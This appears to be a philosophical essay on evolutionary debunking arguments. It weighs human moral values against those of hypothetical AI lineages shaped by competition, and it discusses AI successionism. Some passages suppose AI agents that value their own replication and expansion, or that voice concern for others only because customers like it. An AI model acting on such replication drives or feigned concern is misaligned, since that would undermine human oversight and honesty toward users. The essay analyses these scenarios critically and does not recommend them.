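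Suppose your ancestor sees one hyena enter a cave, then a different one, and then sees only the first come out. If she thinks that two minus one is zero, she may walk in and die. All that matters to her survival is that a hyena is still in the cave, and we can explain this with words like "one hyena" and "a different hyena", without supposing that numbers exist. So the example doesn't show that the truths of arithmetic themselves helped our ancestors survive. Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, thinks the contrast between mathematics and morality comes partly from confusing truths of arithmetic with truths of logic.

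He also thinks that people confuse justifying our beliefs about a subject with explaining how those beliefs came to be reliable. In *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, he starts from Gilbert Harman's observation that physicists need mathematical principles to explain what they observe but never seem to need moral ones. Physicists' need for mathematics may be a good reason to believe in it, but it doesn't explain how our evolved brains came to form true beliefs about numbers.

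Debunkers sometimes argue that our moral beliefs would have been the same even if the moral facts had been different. If neglecting children had been right, selection would still have made us think it wrong. Our mathematical beliefs, they say, would have changed if the mathematical facts had been different. In his survey *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, Christopher Cowie sets out Clarke-Doane's answer. Basic moral truths, if there are any, are necessary, so they could not have been different while our beliefs stayed the same. The debunker may say that we can at least conceive of different moral truths. But we can also conceive of different mathematical facts, and we have no reason to think that our mathematical beliefs would have changed to fit them.

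Cowie warns that this doesn't settle the matter, because whether a belief would have changed with the facts is a different question from whether it is reliable. The debunker could restate her objection as one about explanation. She could also accept that morality and mathematics are equally vulnerable and be an anti-realist about both. That is a smaller concession than it sounds, since she could still do arithmetic without believing that numbers exist independently of us. The comparison with mathematics therefore works best against someone who is a confident realist about numbers but a debunker about morality.

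For such a person, the defence would cover both humans and AIs. Suppose competition has favoured AI agents that are good at arithmetic. Nobody would tell them to distrust their sums because competition produced the ability. If moral beliefs really are on a par with mathematical ones, the fact that selection didn't aim at truth doesn't by itself discredit an AI's moral beliefs or ours. But this wouldn't make the AI's moral beliefs correct, or settle whose are right where they conflict with ours.

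Clarke-Doane thinks mathematics and ethics differ in an important way. In mathematics, two systems with incompatible axioms might both be true, each of its own objects, and mathematicians can work with either. Suppose that, likewise, human morality is true of human goodness and AI morality of another kind of goodness. If both sides want the same power station, somebody still has to decide who gets it. According to Cowie and Rowland, Ramon Das has replied that mathematicians would face a matching question about what to believe. Even if he is right, mathematicians can usually leave that question open, whereas the dispute over the power station has to be settled soon.

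### The same move made about ideas

People also use arguments about origins against one another's opinions, including opinions about AI. Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* treats ideas as things that vary, spread and compete. He says successionism could relieve other discomforts besides the strain on people who build AI. Everyone may feel sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, most of us have learned to think of technology as progress, and few like to be on the losing side of history. An idea that relieves all this at once has an advantage in spreading, whether or not it is true. He expects the pressure to be strongest on people close to the development of powerful AI.

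Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but this explanation of its popularity couldn't show that he is right. Faggella, like Marx, gives reasons we can assess on their merits. But if many AI engineers come to believe in successionism, and relief from guilt would have led them to believe it whether or not it was true, their agreement is little evidence that it is true.

Kulveit's explanation might also be wrong. One reader doubts that successionists feel the tension, and suspects that most of them assume progress is good and never think about the downside. Kulveit quotes successionists but gives no evidence about what they felt before they were converted. If he is right, successionism should be more common among engineers who once worried about AI than among equally well-informed engineers who never did, which one could check.

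The reader who said that one could write much the same essay about AI safety also complained that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering them. The comparison with AI safety is a parity premise, and it is partly right. Fear gets attention, and people who warn of catastrophe get to be heroes. Kulveit agrees that he has "somewhat overlapping concerns" about the ideas of people who expect doom, and has notes for a post about them. But his mechanism doesn't carry over neatly, because believing that your work may kill everyone doesn't obviously make you feel better. Someone who wanted to debunk concern about AI safety would need a different mechanism, and evidence that it was influencing what people believe.

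Even if the reader found that warnings about AI spread because sounding the alarm is thrilling, successionism would be no better supported than before. Both views are disputed, so neither can vindicate the other, and the same is true of human and AI values. But some ideas that spread because they are comforting are true. Parents terrified of smallpox must have been very glad to hear that vaccination worked, and it did work. So an idea's emotional appeal doesn't show that it is false, whether the idea is successionism or the view that AI is dangerous.

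## Can either side vouch for its own values?

Casting doubt on the origin of AI values does not vindicate human values, but explaining how human values could be accurate despite their own origin might. Some moral realists accept that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs without regard to moral truth, but argue that it would have brought those beliefs fairly close to the truth anyway. If they are right, the evolutionary origin of human values is not a reason to dismiss them.

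### Survival, pleasure and rights

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, thinks the hardest question for realists is why our moral beliefs match the moral truths. He defends robust realism, the view that moral truths don't depend on our attitudes and don't cause anything. On this view, neither the truths nor our beliefs can have produced the other.

Two things can match without either affecting the other. The church clocks on opposite sides of a valley may strike noon together because the same man sets them both every Sunday. A third-factor reply explains the match between moral beliefs and moral truths in this way, and the third factor that Enoch proposes is survival. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) sets out his reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

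1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection favours creatures whose attitudes help them to survive and reproduce.
3. So selection has tended to make us value things that really are good.
4. So we should expect our moral beliefs to match the moral truths to some extent, though the truths had no effect on the beliefs.

The first step is meant to claim only that survival is somewhat good, and it may be good only because it makes other good things possible. People's moral beliefs needn't match the moral truths closely either. Realists already expect people to make moral mistakes, and people who start with a few roughly true beliefs can improve on them by removing inconsistencies and drawing analogies.

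It does seem convenient that selection favored something good. Enoch answers that selection could hardly have favored anything except survival and reproduction, so perhaps the outcome couldn't have been different. He also thinks one coincidence is easier to accept than many. With his reply, a realist has to explain only why the thing selection favors is good, rather than why we are right about kindness, promises and pain. He admits that some luck remains, and says our ability to do mathematics depends on similar luck.

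In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune starts from pleasure and pain. People pursue what they enjoy, so selection favoured ancestors who enjoyed nourishing food, sex, their children's welfare and high standing in the group. We then came to think these things good. If pleasure is usually good for whoever feels it, these beliefs tend to be true, because selection made the things pleasant and their pleasantness makes them good. Our ancestors didn't have to detect any moral truths, because selection created both the value and the belief in it, and would have done so with almost anything it led us to enjoy.

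Street objects that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature feeling it is inclined to make it stop, so the badness of pain depends on an attitude. Skarsaune replies that realists such as Parfit claim only that moral truths are independent of our beliefs and judgements, so on their view the badness of pain can still depend on someone's disliking it.

Skarsaune's reply covers only a small part of morality. It shows at most that pleasure is good for the person who has it. On this account, a man who enjoys humiliating his rivals gets something good for him, and nothing in the mechanism counts against the humiliation. Skarsaune grants that selection may have misled us elsewhere but thinks its influence is weaker there. He points out, for example, that Christian ethics rejects answering ill with ill, and that most people he knows reject treating outsiders worse than insiders.

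He also considers what follows if his assumption about pleasure and pain is false. We would then be wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, or that root-canal surgery is better with an anaesthetic than without. A great many of our evaluative beliefs would be false whatever their history, so he says this consequence is no objection to realism.

The philosopher Erik Wielenberg's version is about rights. According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, an account on a critic's website, his third factor is a set of evolved mental faculties, such as reason, that helped people survive and that they need in order to believe they have rights. It is widely agreed that, if there are rights, having certain faculties is enough to have them. So if there are rights, anyone who can form the belief has the faculties that make it true. Lutz's *The Reliability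 Challenge in Moral Epistemology* explains that Wielenberg relies on a "making" relation, by which natural facts bring about moral ones. Even if a moral fact causes nothing, our belief in it will tend to be true if the fact and the belief share a source.

### The same reply from an AI lineage

Now imagine a lineage of AI agents that has come through thousands of rounds of copying, in which the agents that cared most about being copied usually were. Suppose that, unlike a flytrap, these agents have moral beliefs, and that their firmest belief is that replication is good. A human debunker tells them that they believe this only because agents that believed it left more copies. An AI philosopher answers:

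1. Replication is at least somewhat good.
2. Competition favours agents whose attitudes help them to replicate.
3. So competition has tended to make us value things that really are good.
4. So we should expect our moral beliefs to match the moral truths to some extent.

The AI philosopher can follow the same steps as the human argument and answer objections in the same way. Competition could hardly have rewarded anything except getting copied. The argument doesn't need replication to be good in itself, because a lineage that dies out can't do anything else worthwhile. The two arguments even assume similar goods, since Philosophical Disquisitions counts reproduction as well as survival among the goods that the human argument assumes.

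A human reader will probably find the AI's first premise silly and the human one obvious, perhaps with good reason. When a person survives, somebody goes on enjoying meals and friendships, whereas copying an agent that feels nothing may benefit nobody. But this reason assumes that what matters is whether somebody benefits, and an agent that cared only about replication wouldn't accept that. The two replies have the same form and differ only in a moral premise, so preferring one to the other requires taking a side on that premise.

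Skarsaune's reply extends to the AI lineage if its members can feel. If competition has produced agents that enjoy being copied, then his assumption that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad implies that being copied is usually good for them, and a human who accepts the assumption has to agree. If the agents feel nothing, the assumption doesn't support their values, but they can still make a parallel argument that if replication is usually good, competition has pushed their beliefs towards the truth, and if it isn't, nearly all their evaluative beliefs are false and would be false whatever their history. People find this reasoning reassuring about pain because they can't seriously doubt that pain is bad. The agents might find it just as hard to doubt that replication is good.

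Wielenberg's reply extends even more easily. An agent that can wonder whether it has rights presumably has something like reason. If reason is enough for having rights, the agent has them and so do we. That would be a reason for humans and AI agents not to destroy each other, but it wouldn't tell anyone whose values should prevail. (If rights also require consciousness, the agents may have no rights to claim.)

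A third-factor reply may be sound for humans and unsound for AI agents, or the other way round. But being able to give one doesn't favour either lineage, because any lineage with a settled view of the good could give one. Similarly, an employer can't choose between two applicants using references they wrote for themselves. One of the references may be completely accurate, but any applicant would have written a glowing one.

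### Begging the question

Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, compares third-factor replies to the answer a patient gives when an optometrist warns that he may be colour-blind. The patient points at a chair and says that it is blue and looks blue to him, so he can't be colour-blind. Likewise, when the debunker questions our moral beliefs, the realist answers with a moral belief.

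Enoch defends the assumption that survival is good by saying it is hard to deny. Lenman (2014) replies in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation* that, given how we evolved, we would find it hard to deny. The AI case strengthens his point, because hardly anyone would be persuaded if AI agents selected for replicating told us it was hard to deny that replication is good.

Koon's objection rests on a principle of independence, which says that when you learn something that casts doubt on one of your abilities, you should judge your reliability without using that ability. If a drug has impaired your mathematical reasoning, you should set aside your mathematical intuitions when deciding what to do, but you can still rely on what you know about drugs. Koon imagines an astrologer who is told that planets have no conceivable way of influencing our lives, and who replies that she has seen in the stars that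 her horoscopes are reliable. By this standard, neither humans nor AI agents may defend their moral beliefs by appealing to those same beliefs. Koon also rules out relying on the claim that goodness depends partly on well-being, since it may seem plausible only because of our evolved moral sense.

In defense of third-factor replies, Lutz argues that Enoch is trying to meet a demand for an explanation of how moral beliefs and truths could match, and that failing to give one would be a weakness in realism as a theory rather than proof that our moral beliefs are unjustified. Someone who is only giving that explanation may assume that survival is good, just as someone explaining how a key opens a lock may assume that the key fits. Sinclair similarly distinguishes between assuming a moral truth to explain our moral beliefs, which may beg the question, and assuming one to test whether the debunker's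 conclusion follows from her premises.

These answers make the third-factor reply easier to defend but less useful to Anna's opponents. If the third-factor reply explains how our beliefs could match the truth without supporting the assumption that they do, the AI's reply succeeds too. Each side has shown that its values could be correct despite their history, but neither has given the other any reason to think they are.

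### Vavova's dilemma

The two sides disagree about whether anyone may use moral assumptions in answering a debunker. Vavova argues that the debunker's case fails whether or not such assumptions are allowed. The debunker can't just say that selection favors fitness rather than truth, since that holds equally of our beliefs about cliffs and tigers, which nobody wants to debunk. The debunker also needs a premise Vavova calls Gap, which says that the true moral beliefs differ from the adaptive ones. Most people accept this. For example, having as many babies as possible might spread your genes, but it isn't a duty.

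Suppose someone shows you two sealed boxes and asks how likely they are to contain the same sort of thing. If she won't tell you anything about the contents, you can't say. Likewise, you can't tell that the true moral beliefs differ from the adaptive ones unless you know something about what the true ones are like. So the debunker faces a dilemma:

- If we may use moral assumptions, we can assume that pain is bad and survival is good. Selection inclined us to believe both, so at least some of our moral beliefs are in order, and we can use them to correct the rest.
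- If we may not use any, we have no idea what morality requires, and therefore no reason to accept Gap. Without Gap, the debunker hasn't shown that our moral beliefs are probably mistaken.

Vavova thinks that debunkers can't supply the evidence they promised that our moral beliefs are mistaken. She doesn't claim that this vindicates those beliefs. A sceptic could still demand that we prove them correct without assuming anything the sceptic doubts, but most of our other beliefs would also fail that test, for reasons that have nothing to do with evolution.

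Anna also has to choose whether to let people use moral assumptions. If she does, they can use some human values to correct others, and she can't dismiss all human values. If she doesn't, she has no reason to think that human values are probably mistaken or that the successors' values are any better.

The dilemma has a stranger effect on the AI lineage. On human assumptions, our values look mostly right and a devotion to replication alone looks badly wrong, while on the agents' assumptions their values look right and ours look confused. But a lineage that thought replication was the only good would also reject Gap, because it would see little difference between the true moral beliefs and the ones that helped it replicate. Vavova's version of the debunking argument would therefore fail from the start on the lineage's own assumptions. Humans are open to the argument because we think there is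 more to morality than leaving descendants. It would be odd to treat containing only what selection rewards as a point in favour of a set of values.

Koon rejects the principle that Vavova relies on, that you need to know something about a subject to learn that you are a bad judge of it. He imagines Luke, a child born completely insensitive to moral considerations. Luke hears the word "morality" on television and asks his mother whether he is a reliable judge of it. She says no. Luke now has good reason to distrust his moral judgement, though he has no idea what morality is.

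The more important disagreement is about chance. Vavova discusses someone who knows no American history and picks the nineteenth president by drawing one of 45 names from a hat. She says he should distrust the result because he knows the hat has no connection with who was president. To distrust our evolved values for the same reason, we would have to know that evolution has no connection with moral truth.

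Koon answers that we can sometimes recognise a bad method from its structure. Suppose each pocket of a roulette wheel stands for a different collection of beliefs about some subject, and the collections largely contradict one another. Most of them must then contain many false beliefs, so a spin of the wheel will probably land on a bad collection, whatever the subject is. Koon thinks morality evolved in a similar way, because small changes in our ancestors' genes or surroundings would have led to very different moral instincts.

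Koon's example is the difference between chimpanzees and bonobos, which share 99.6 per cent of their genes. Chimpanzees are violent and males dominate, while bonobos are much more peaceful and coalitions of females are in charge. The primatologist Richard Wrangham traces the difference to gorillas, which competed with chimpanzees for food on the north bank of the Congo River. Bonobos evolved on the south bank, where there were no gorillas. Koon thinks that if a few thousand gorillas made that much difference, we might easily have ended up with a quite different morality.

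Koon seems right about roulette, but he concedes in a note that a few instincts probably didn't depend on such accidents, since selection would have favoured them almost anywhere. His examples include the tendency to see one's own pain as bad and mothers' affection for their children. Third-factor replies start from beliefs close to these. Koon's objection from chance therefore largely doesn't apply to them, and he has to rely on his other objection, that selection favoured them for a reason unconnected with truth.

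If Hendrycks is right about where competition leads, AI lineages with very different starting points would all end up valuing their own replication. The successors' values would then be less of an accident than ours, as Anna might point out, but that isn't a reason to trust them. A process can predictably produce the same values without being any better at picking the right ones.

### Two thermometers

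Bogardus (2016), in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, thinks that most debunking arguments fail. He proposes a better one, modelled on an argument about religion. The philosopher Philip Kitcher observed that if today's Christians had been born among Aboriginal Australians, they would have believed in the Dreamtime as firmly as they now believe in the Resurrection, and on the same sort of basis. The moral counterpart, which Bogardus calls the argument from symmetry, goes roughly like this:

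1. Selection shaped our moral faculty to produce adaptive beliefs, not true ones.
2. So if our species had evolved elsewhere and formed its moral beliefs in the same way, those beliefs could easily have contradicted the ones we have.
3. It is unclear whether we are in a better position to judge moral questions than we would have been then.
4. So our moral beliefs don't amount to knowledge.

Suppose your thermometer reads 70 degrees and your friend's reads 80 in the same room, and you have no independent reason to trust one over the other. Believing yours because it is yours would be arbitrary. Bogardus thinks it would be equally arbitrary if there were no friend and you discovered that your thermometer could easily have read 80. In this analogy, the reading of 80 stands for the moral beliefs of Darwin's bees, or of humans who had evolved like bees. Bogardus adds that we are worse off than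 the thermometers' owners, because thermometers are at least made to measure temperature.

This argument is harder for Vavova to answer than the usual one. She could say that Bogardus is demanding proof of our innocence, which she thinks a debunker isn't entitled to do. But the thermometer example shows that the demand is sometimes reasonable. You can trust an untested thermometer until you find another one that gives a different reading.

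Bogardus thinks that the argument works only against people who think that all our moral judgements depend on states such as disgust or attraction, which our evolved moral faculty produces. Rationalists escape it, he thinks, because they hold that we can sometimes see directly that something is wrong, without relying on a feeling. If a friend insists that five plus five is fifty-five, you don't need to treat her judgement as equally reliable. People who think that God has revealed moral truths to them are in a similar position, since they believe they have heard from an expert.

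Naturalists, who treat the methods of science as the only basic source of evidence, can't appeal to revelation, and Bogardus thinks that direct insight into moral truth would be very surprising if naturalism were true. They must therefore give up realism, accept a rationalism that fits badly with their other views, or stop being naturalists. He cites a survey of philosophers in which 49.8 per cent accepted or leaned towards naturalism, but only 27.7 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral anti-realism. At least a fifth of the respondents therefore favoured naturalism without favouring anti-realism, though he warns that the response rate was low.

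The contrary thinkers in Bogardus's argument are merely possible, and he admits that one might reasonably worry less about them than about actual ones. If a real competition produced AI agents whose moral beliefs opposed ours, the contrary thinkers would be actual, and that reason for worrying less would no longer apply.

An agent with goals but no moral beliefs cannot confirm ours. Agents that learned their moral beliefs from human writing could easily agree with us without confirming that we are right, just as a thermometer set to match another will agree with it even if the other is wrong.

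Where AI agents disagree with us, independent evidence against the process that shaped one side's values could break the symmetry, just as learning that one of two thermometers had been left in the sun would give us reason to trust the other. Anna could say that the agents reason better than we do, but that helps her only if better reasoning leads to moral truth, which she also had to assume earlier when she hoped that successors would correct their own values. Ben could say that the agents' competition was harsher than ours, but harsher competition isn't obviously a worse guide to moral truth.

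If nothing breaks the symmetry, we should be less sure of our moral beliefs, but we have no reason to adopt the agents' beliefs instead. If someone's thermometer disagrees with an equally good one, switching to the other would be as arbitrary as trusting her own. The agents should be less sure of their beliefs too. Bogardus's argument therefore challenges human moral knowledge and still supports Ben's modest conclusion.

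Both sides can also give the rationalist's reply that they simply see what is good. An AI agent might say that it just sees that replication is good, and a human rationalist would think it mistaken, as she would a friend who gets a sum wrong. She can't show the agent that she is the one who sees what is good, but she may still be right. In the same way, you can know that you are awake now, even though a man who is dreaming may be certain that he is awake.

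### Neutral ground

To say that the two sets of values are level, Anna needs a standpoint that relies on neither. Koon's independence requirement describes one in which we can use biology, computer science and logic, but no moral beliefs from either side. He thinks that from there we would judge our own moral faculty to be unreliable, and his reasons would apply to the agents' faculty too. Vavova thinks we couldn't judge whether either faculty was reliable. Anna can't call the two sets equally good on either view, because that is itself an evaluative belief.

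Humans and AI agents might do better to look for beliefs they share. If both think that pain is usually bad, they can argue about which policies would cause less of it. A lineage that cared only about replication would have no reason to accept that starting point, so it isn't neutral. But humans and AI agents who do accept it could still settle disputes about policy without proving it to everyone else.

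Suppose there is no common ground, and a woman still prefers human values. Whether she has a justification or only a preference depends on what justification requires. If her beliefs only need to be true and formed in a way that reliably leads to true ones, she may have a justification, provided that the first premise of some third-factor reply is true. She would be like a person who knows she is awake without independent evidence for it. If justification requires evidence that doesn't depend on the beliefs in question, as Koon holds, she has none for her moral beliefs and is left with only a preference. The same goes for an AI agent that prefers its own values.

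The difference matters in practice because, as realists sometimes point out, we treat a clash of preferences differently from a clash over facts. When two friends want to see different films, it seems fair to take turns. When one knows that a mushroom is poisonous and the other thinks it is safe, taking turns makes no sense. So if attachment to human values is only a preference, someone might say that fairness requires humans to give the agents' preferences equal weight. But that demand isn't neutral. A human who gives way to the agents because of it is acting on a human value, and the agents might not give way in return.

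Even finding a neutral standpoint might not settle the matter. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that knowing the mind-independent facts about what we ought to do wouldn't settle what to do. On his view, if we learned that replication is in fact the highest good, we could still have to decide whether to help the agents replicate. Some philosophers, including Lenman, go further and think that people can have good reasons to act on values they merely happen to have, without support from a neutral standpoint.

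## Debunking only part of a set of values

Anna objects to human morality as a whole, but human values have different histories. Suppose one man gives a kidney to his daughter and another gives one to a stranger he will never meet. Natural selection easily explains why the first man thinks he ought to, since his daughter carries half his genes. It is much harder to see how selection could have favoured the second man's belief that a stranger's life matters as much as anyone's.

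A more careful critic than Anna could therefore use a local debunking argument, which targets only some moral beliefs. She could attack people's partiality to their families, tribes and species, but not the belief that everyone who can suffer matters equally. This is the strongest way to argue that debunking discredits human values more than AI values, because people's reluctance to make way for AI looks a lot like partiality to their own species. If the AI successors cared impartially about everyone, the critic could discredit that reluctance without discrediting the successors' values.

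### The argument for universal benevolence

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that two principles were equally reasonable. According to rational egoism, a person has reason to promote only her own good. According to universal benevolence, the good of one individual is no more important, from the point of view of the universe, than the good of any other. The two conflict whenever someone could give up some of her own good to bring about a greater good for others. Sidgwick despaired of finding a rational way to choose between them.

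De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, think that evolution helps us choose which moral beliefs to keep. They accept much of Street's case, and agree that selection gave us most of our moral beliefs, such as the belief that incest is wrong, without regard to their truth. But they think selection doesn't explain the belief in universal benevolence, because people who acted on it would sometimes sacrifice their own vital interests for strangers, which is a poor way to spread one's genes. They think we grasp it by reason, as we grasp truths of mathematics. The ability to reason helped our ancestors survive, and people who had it could also use it to discover truths that were of no use to them.

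Hooker (2016) sets out the method behind this in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*. If two widely shared intuitions conflict, and a process that doesn't track the truth explains only one of them, we have good reason to favour the other. The method helps utilitarians in particular, because many objections to utilitarianism rely on intuitions that selection might explain, such as the intuition that we owe more to our relatives than to strangers.

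It isn't obvious that egoism does worse than benevolence on this test. Crisp (2025), in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, points out that selection would favour neither in its pure form, but something like concern for one's kin, with some bias towards oneself. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he wouldn't lay down his life for his brother but would for two brothers or eight cousins, a sacrifice a pure egoist wouldn't make.

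Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, answered an earlier version of this objection. They concede that egoism is not exactly what selection would favour, but think it comes much closer than benevolence does. Someone who looks after herself can have more children and help the ones she has, whereas sacrificing her own interests to help strangers will seldom spread her genes. They expect selection to make people care about themselves, their kin, those they cooperate with and the members of a group of perhaps 200, but nobody else. Even so, they call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

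Hooker raises the different doubt that even if selection doesn't explain the belief in universal benevolence, something else that doesn't track the truth might. For example, people may have adopted it because they believed in a perfectly impartial and benevolent god. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that the lack of an evolutionary explanation doesn't prove an intuition true.

Crisp has nevertheless moved towards their view of egoism. He imagines visiting two planets. On one, rational beings are willing to waste good things for no reason. On the other, they don't care whether a benefit goes to themselves or to somebody else. He doubts the first group's rationality more. But he suspects that most people would find it self-evident that they owe more to their own children than to others. He recommends suspending judgement because equally able philosophers disagree about such questions.

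### Whether the debunking can stop at partiality

Kahane compares the move from partial to impartial concern to the case of a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Somebody objects that his own grass isn't special, so if he counts any blades he should count all the blades in the world. But if counting blades of grass is pointless, counting more of them is pointless too. Similarly, if our concern for people close to us is discredited by its evolutionary origin, extending it to everybody can't restore its credibility.

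De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that universal benevolence is a separate insight, which people can reach without extending their feelings for family to strangers. Whether they are right depends partly on how people come to believe in it, which is hard to establish. For example, a man who gives a kidney to a stranger may have reasoned that all people matter equally, or he may have responded to a photograph of someone who reminded him of his brother.

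Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants for the sake of argument that selection can't explain the belief in universal benevolence. That principle requires us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good is. Utilitarians usually add that suffering is bad and happiness is good. Yet selection explains the belief that pain is bad at least as well as it explains partiality. Kahane quotes Street, who asks how many descendants a creature would leave if it enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking. So if evolution discredits the belief that we should favour our kin, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad.

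De Lazari-Radek and Singer anticipated this problem. They answered that if every theory of well-being has a debunking explanation, none has an advantage over the others in that respect, and the choice between them is the same as before. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members disagree about why their leader is so great. If they discover that they admire him only because somebody brainwashed them, they shouldn't resume that argument, because they no longer have any reason to think he is great.

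He adds that the theories aren't equally vulnerable to debunking. Natural selection doesn't easily explain the belief that the best life is one of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. A consistent debunker might therefore have to prefer these accounts of well-being to the view that pain is bad, which hardly any utilitarian would accept.

Kahane argues that each way the debunker could defend the belief that suffering is bad also defends partiality. If she appeals to rational reflection, many parents will report that their belief in a special duty to their children survives it too. If she gives a third-factor reply, which assumes that pain is bad, parents could just as well assume that they owe more to their own children. She could also give up realism and say that pain is bad because we mind it. But then the debunking argument no longer undermines partiality, and universal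 benevolence becomes hard to defend, because most people's attitudes are far from impartial.

Jaquet (2018), in *Evolution and utilitarianism*, tries to protect utilitarianism from debunking by being a realist about only part of it. On his hybrid view, moral truths don't depend on our attitudes, but truths about what is good for a person do. We can still know through reason that we should count everyone's good equally. On this view, pain is bad for you because you dislike it. Natural selection gave you that dislike, but you know what you dislike, so your belief that pain is bad for you is true despite its evolutionary origin.

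Jaquet has independent reasons for treating well-being and morality differently. It would be strange if something could be good for a person who would never find it at all attractive, even if she were fully informed. To know whether Charles Manson's career as a killer was good for him, we would need to know something about his mental life, but we can judge that the killings were wrong without knowing anything about it.

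One objection is that the rule "what is good for you is what you want" doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so an evolutionary argument might debunk it too. Jaquet replies that selection probably didn't favour belief in the rule, since our desires already move us without it. He admits this is speculative.

If the hybrid view works, the critic can debunk partiality and still hold that suffering is bad. But she must also apply the view to AI agents. If what is good for someone is whatever satisfies her desires, and an agent really desires to be copied, then being copied is good for that agent, and universal benevolence requires us to count it. A lineage that made a million copies of itself, each wanting further copies, might soon hold most of the desires in the world. Jaquet is defending utilitarianism and doesn't discuss this case. Someone who adopted his view to avoid Kahane's dilemma might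 be alarmed by how much weight it gives to agents that care only about replicating.

### Whether humans matter more

The critic also wants to debunk the belief that humans have a special moral standing. In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet attacks the belief that human interests matter more than similar interests of other animals. He traces this belief largely to tribalism, an evolved tendency to favour one's own group. In one experiment, psychologists openly divided people into two groups at random and asked them to hand out money. Participants would accept less for their own group if that put it further ahead of the other group. In another, British participants matched animal words with French names more often than with English ones. Jaquet concludes that we think of animals much as we think of foreigners.

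He finds two faults in tribalism as a source of moral beliefs. It evolved for reasons unconnected with moral truth, and it has produced a great many false beliefs, including racist ones. The second fault should worry even people who don't accept evolutionary debunking, because it doesn't depend on any claim about evolution.

Jaquet also answers Kahane's worry that the argument will extend to every moral belief. He thinks we have much stronger evidence that tribalism evolved than that our whole moral sense did. Moral intuition may just be general reasoning applied to moral questions. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who points out that our ancestors didn't need to see the stars, but eyes that could see things on Earth could see stars too. This may protect an abstract principle like universal benevolence, but it does less to protect the belief that pain is bad, which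 selection could easily have produced without reasoning.

Jaquet grants that his argument only removes a reason for thinking that humans matter more than animals. But he thinks this is enough to reject that view, because other intuitions count against it. Most of us think it would be wrong to treat peaceful, intelligent aliens as we treat animals, even though they aren't human. If the intuition that humans matter more is unreliable, we have less reason to doubt the one about aliens. The intuition about aliens seems to apply to AI systems too, if they have interests.

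He also suggests calculating how much confidence a person should lose. Suppose a woman is 90 per cent sure that humans matter more than animals. Tribalism supplies 30 points of her confidence, and another 20 come from the discomfort of eating animals while being fond of them, which makes it convenient to believe that they don't matter much. Jaquet would subtract both and leave her with at most 40. The method gives strange results in extreme cases. If those influences supplied all 90 points, it would leave her certain that humans don't matter more, when she ought to be unsure because she has learned nothing that counts against the belief.

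According to Dale and Saad, a local argument that discredited our beliefs about humans' superior standing would leave a gap in our views about how humans and AIs compare, and we might have to fill that gap before we could solve the alignment problem. In their example, humans are biased against digital minds and so leave out those minds' preferences when combining everyone's preferences into a set of values for an AI. If the bias exists only because of the kinds of cooperation that were open to our ancestors, the argument might well discredit that exclusion, but it wouldn't settle how much weight the digital minds should get.

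They also warn that an AI that learned to accept Jaquet's argument might take it too far. It might notice that loyalty to friends and family is tribal too, and drop justified beliefs about their importance. Jaquet thinks these beliefs come from kin altruism and reciprocity rather than tribalism, but he allows that they may be unjustified for the same kind of reason.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett reached a similar view of the human species in 2024 without using a debunking argument. He calls it speciesist to want to preserve the species for its own sake, beyond the interests of the people in it, because this rules out in advance that a civilisation of AIs could be just as valuable. He also compares a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch with an AI's desire to make a paperclip. Neither goal looks much worthier than the other, but achieving either might satisfy a conscious being, and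 he thinks the satisfaction is what matters. He still thinks that the deaths of everyone now alive would be very bad, and that aligning AI with human preferences would clearly benefit living people.

Barnett's case is utilitarian and doesn't rest on the evolutionary origin of anyone's values, so Kahane's dilemma doesn't threaten it. But Anna can't simply adopt his conclusion, because it relies on the human belief that satisfaction is good.

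Panickssery grants that biology hardwired her preference for her own kind, but she keeps it. She wouldn't let anyone sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she feels the same way about humanity. She could accept a very gradual improvement in which each generation endorsed the next, as when apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a scenario in which apes raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the apes and take over.

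A preference alone contains no belief for the critic to undermine. But Panickssery presumably also believes that it is all right to act on this one. Kahane notes that although debunking can't show that an attitude is unjustified, it can show that we aren't justified in believing that it is justified. Panickssery's best support for her belief is that she allows others the same freedom, since she hopes that people can agree on everyone's right to prefer their own families. An AI lineage that favoured its own members could ask for the same right.

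### Which AI values would fall first

The critic also has to apply her test to the AI agents, by asking which of their values competition explains best. If competition would favour agents that spread, as Hendrycks expects, the test would first discredit the desire to be copied, because competition would reward being copied. The test would discredit the desire to expand almost as easily, because an agent with more computing power can run more copies.

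Loyalty to one's lineage would be next. It resembles human family feeling, but selection could make it much stronger. Under Hamilton's rule, Haldane's example of dying to save two brothers only breaks even. An agent would break even by being deleted to save one exact copy, so selection would favour agents that let themselves be deleted to save two. It might also favour agents that felt about rival lineages as tribal people feel about foreigners.

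Suppose an agent also cares about beings outside its lineage who can never do anything for it. Competition wouldn't readily explain this concern, so by de Lazari-Radek and Singer's method it would be the agent's most trustworthy value. But Hooker's caution applies here too. The agent might express concern for everyone because customers like to hear it. Or it might have picked up the concern from human writing, in which case the value is only as well supported as the human belief it came from.

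The critic would therefore find at least as much to discredit in AI values as in human values. People are partial to their families and countries, but they also give kidneys to strangers and send money to places they will never visit. AI agents that had survived a long competition would probably help strangers less, because doing so would put them at a disadvantage against their rivals. Agents that had to keep the trust of many different partners might be an exception, but competition would then explain their generosity too.

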